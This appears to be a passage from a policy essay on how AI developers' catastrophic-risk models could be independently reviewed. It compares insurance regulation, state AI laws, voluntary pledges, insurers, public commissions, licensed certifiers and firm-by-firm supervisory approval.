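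The EU is therefore nearest to reviewing AI risk models, and its approach resembles Solvency II more than Florida's, because the company picks a method and justifies it to a supervisor. But under Solvency II, every insurer's internal model has to estimate the same quantity, a 1-in-200-year loss. Two AI developers could describe the same danger as "moderate" and "1 in 1,000", and the supervisor would have no direct way to compare them.

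### Federal law could replace the state laws

The Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. The congressional majorities elected in November 2026 have promised federal legislation, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). If Congress passed a law that left state laws in place, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules included independent audits. A federal law that overrode state laws could remove the audit requirement altogether.

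### Promises without legal force

Developers have also volunteered for outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators from other organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see systems before release and watch how staff use them, which might reveal more than Florida's visits, which last a few days. But under a pledge, the company can decide whom to admit and what they may publish, and can end the arrangement.

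In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Like the Illinois audit, it concerns how a company governs itself. Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine AI systems directly, but they also depend largely on developers' cooperation for access before release.

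*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited review, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Grades would suit AI risk models because their parts vary greatly in quality. A certifier might have high confidence in the test scores but low confidence in the estimated number of attackers, and a single pass or fail would hide the difference.

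### Could insurers insist on it?

Insurers could refuse cover or charge more unless a developer had an independent reviewer check its risk model. So far, some have preferred to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which builds one of Florida's accepted hurricane models, also writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it made available optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions.

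The AI insurance now on sale mainly covers more ordinary failures. Munich Re, for example, insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers areas including data leaks, harmful output and reliability. A standard like this can help an insurer decide whether a product is fit to insure, but it doesn't estimate a 1-in-200-year loss.

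No insurer or modelling firm appears to have published a catastrophe model for AI comparable to those for hurricanes. Trout and colleagues were still asking modelling firms for basic scenarios in 2026. Cyber catastrophe models are the nearest substitute and could include some attacks that use AI.

Insurers also have a limited financial interest in preventing the largest disasters, because a policy pays only up to its limit. Suppose a developer with $500 million of cover has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a safeguard would reduce this to 1 in 1,000. The safeguard would save society an average of $10 million a year but save the insurer only $0.5 million. An insurer would not pay for much checking to save that amount, and an insurer that excludes AI losses from its policies would save nothing.

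A law could change this by requiring developers to carry insurance for very large losses, as American law requires of nuclear power operators. Insurers would then need an AI catastrophe model to price that insurance, and a regulator could require them to use one that a certifier had accepted. The Florida Commission gets its authority from the same kind of arrangement.

### A public commission

A public commission could review one risk model that several developers would use, and publish the results. The developers would supply new test scores, and the commission would settle shared assumptions, such as the number of criminal groups. This would avoid the duplicated work in Europe's approach to vendors' models.

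An earlier draft of California's SB 813, which the State Assembly analysed, would have created a body of this kind, a standing commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to use. The enacted law instead relies on an existing agency and working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

The main weakness of a commission is that the state may fail to staff it. Five of the Florida Commission's twelve seats are vacant, even though the panel is 31 years old and the work is part-time. AI specialists are probably harder to recruit, since the companies under review also want to hire them. New York's office had one full-time employee about three months before its law was due to take effect.

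### Licensed private certifiers

Private certifiers can hire faster, pay more and specialise, for instance in biology or cyberattacks. Several could test the same system with different methods. California's SB 813 is the closest to this design, but it would resemble Florida's system only if developers were required to use the certifiers.

The weakness is that certifiers depend on the companies they judge for business. California lets them accept fees at market rates, and Illinois lets developers choose their auditors. Both states bar payments that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

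How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. It compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. A lenient judgement about an AI risk model would be harder to expose than a false pollution reading, because an inspector can measure pollution again.

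The cost of testing can also make a certifier dependent on the developer. METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but a certifier that needs such help could find it hard to do the work if the developer objected.

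Illinois and New York already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. They could use similar fees to pay auditors from a common fund and assign the auditors to developers, as in Gujarat. Florida similarly pays the outside experts who make up its Professional Team.

### Approval firm by firm

A supervisor could instead approve each developer's use of its own risk model, as European supervisors do with insurers. This suits developers whose systems and safeguards differ. The supervisor could also apply a version of the use test, requiring the developer to show that managers rely on the risk model when they decide whether to release a system. If the model predicted a tenfold rise in expected harm and managers released the system without discussing the result, the supervisor would have good reason to doubt that they relied on it.

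The main weakness is that the developer builds the model that determines how strictly the supervisor treats the developer. The best evidence that this matters comes from the German banks that underreported their credit risk. The problem could be worse for AI, because an insurer that underestimates flood risk may lose its own capital, whereas much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people with no connection to the developer.

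Standard scenarios and input ranges would limit the damage, but supervisors would also need a response short of a ban. The UK places limits on insurers with doubtful models. An AI supervisor could similarly restrict who may use a system, or for which tasks, until the developer produced better evidence.
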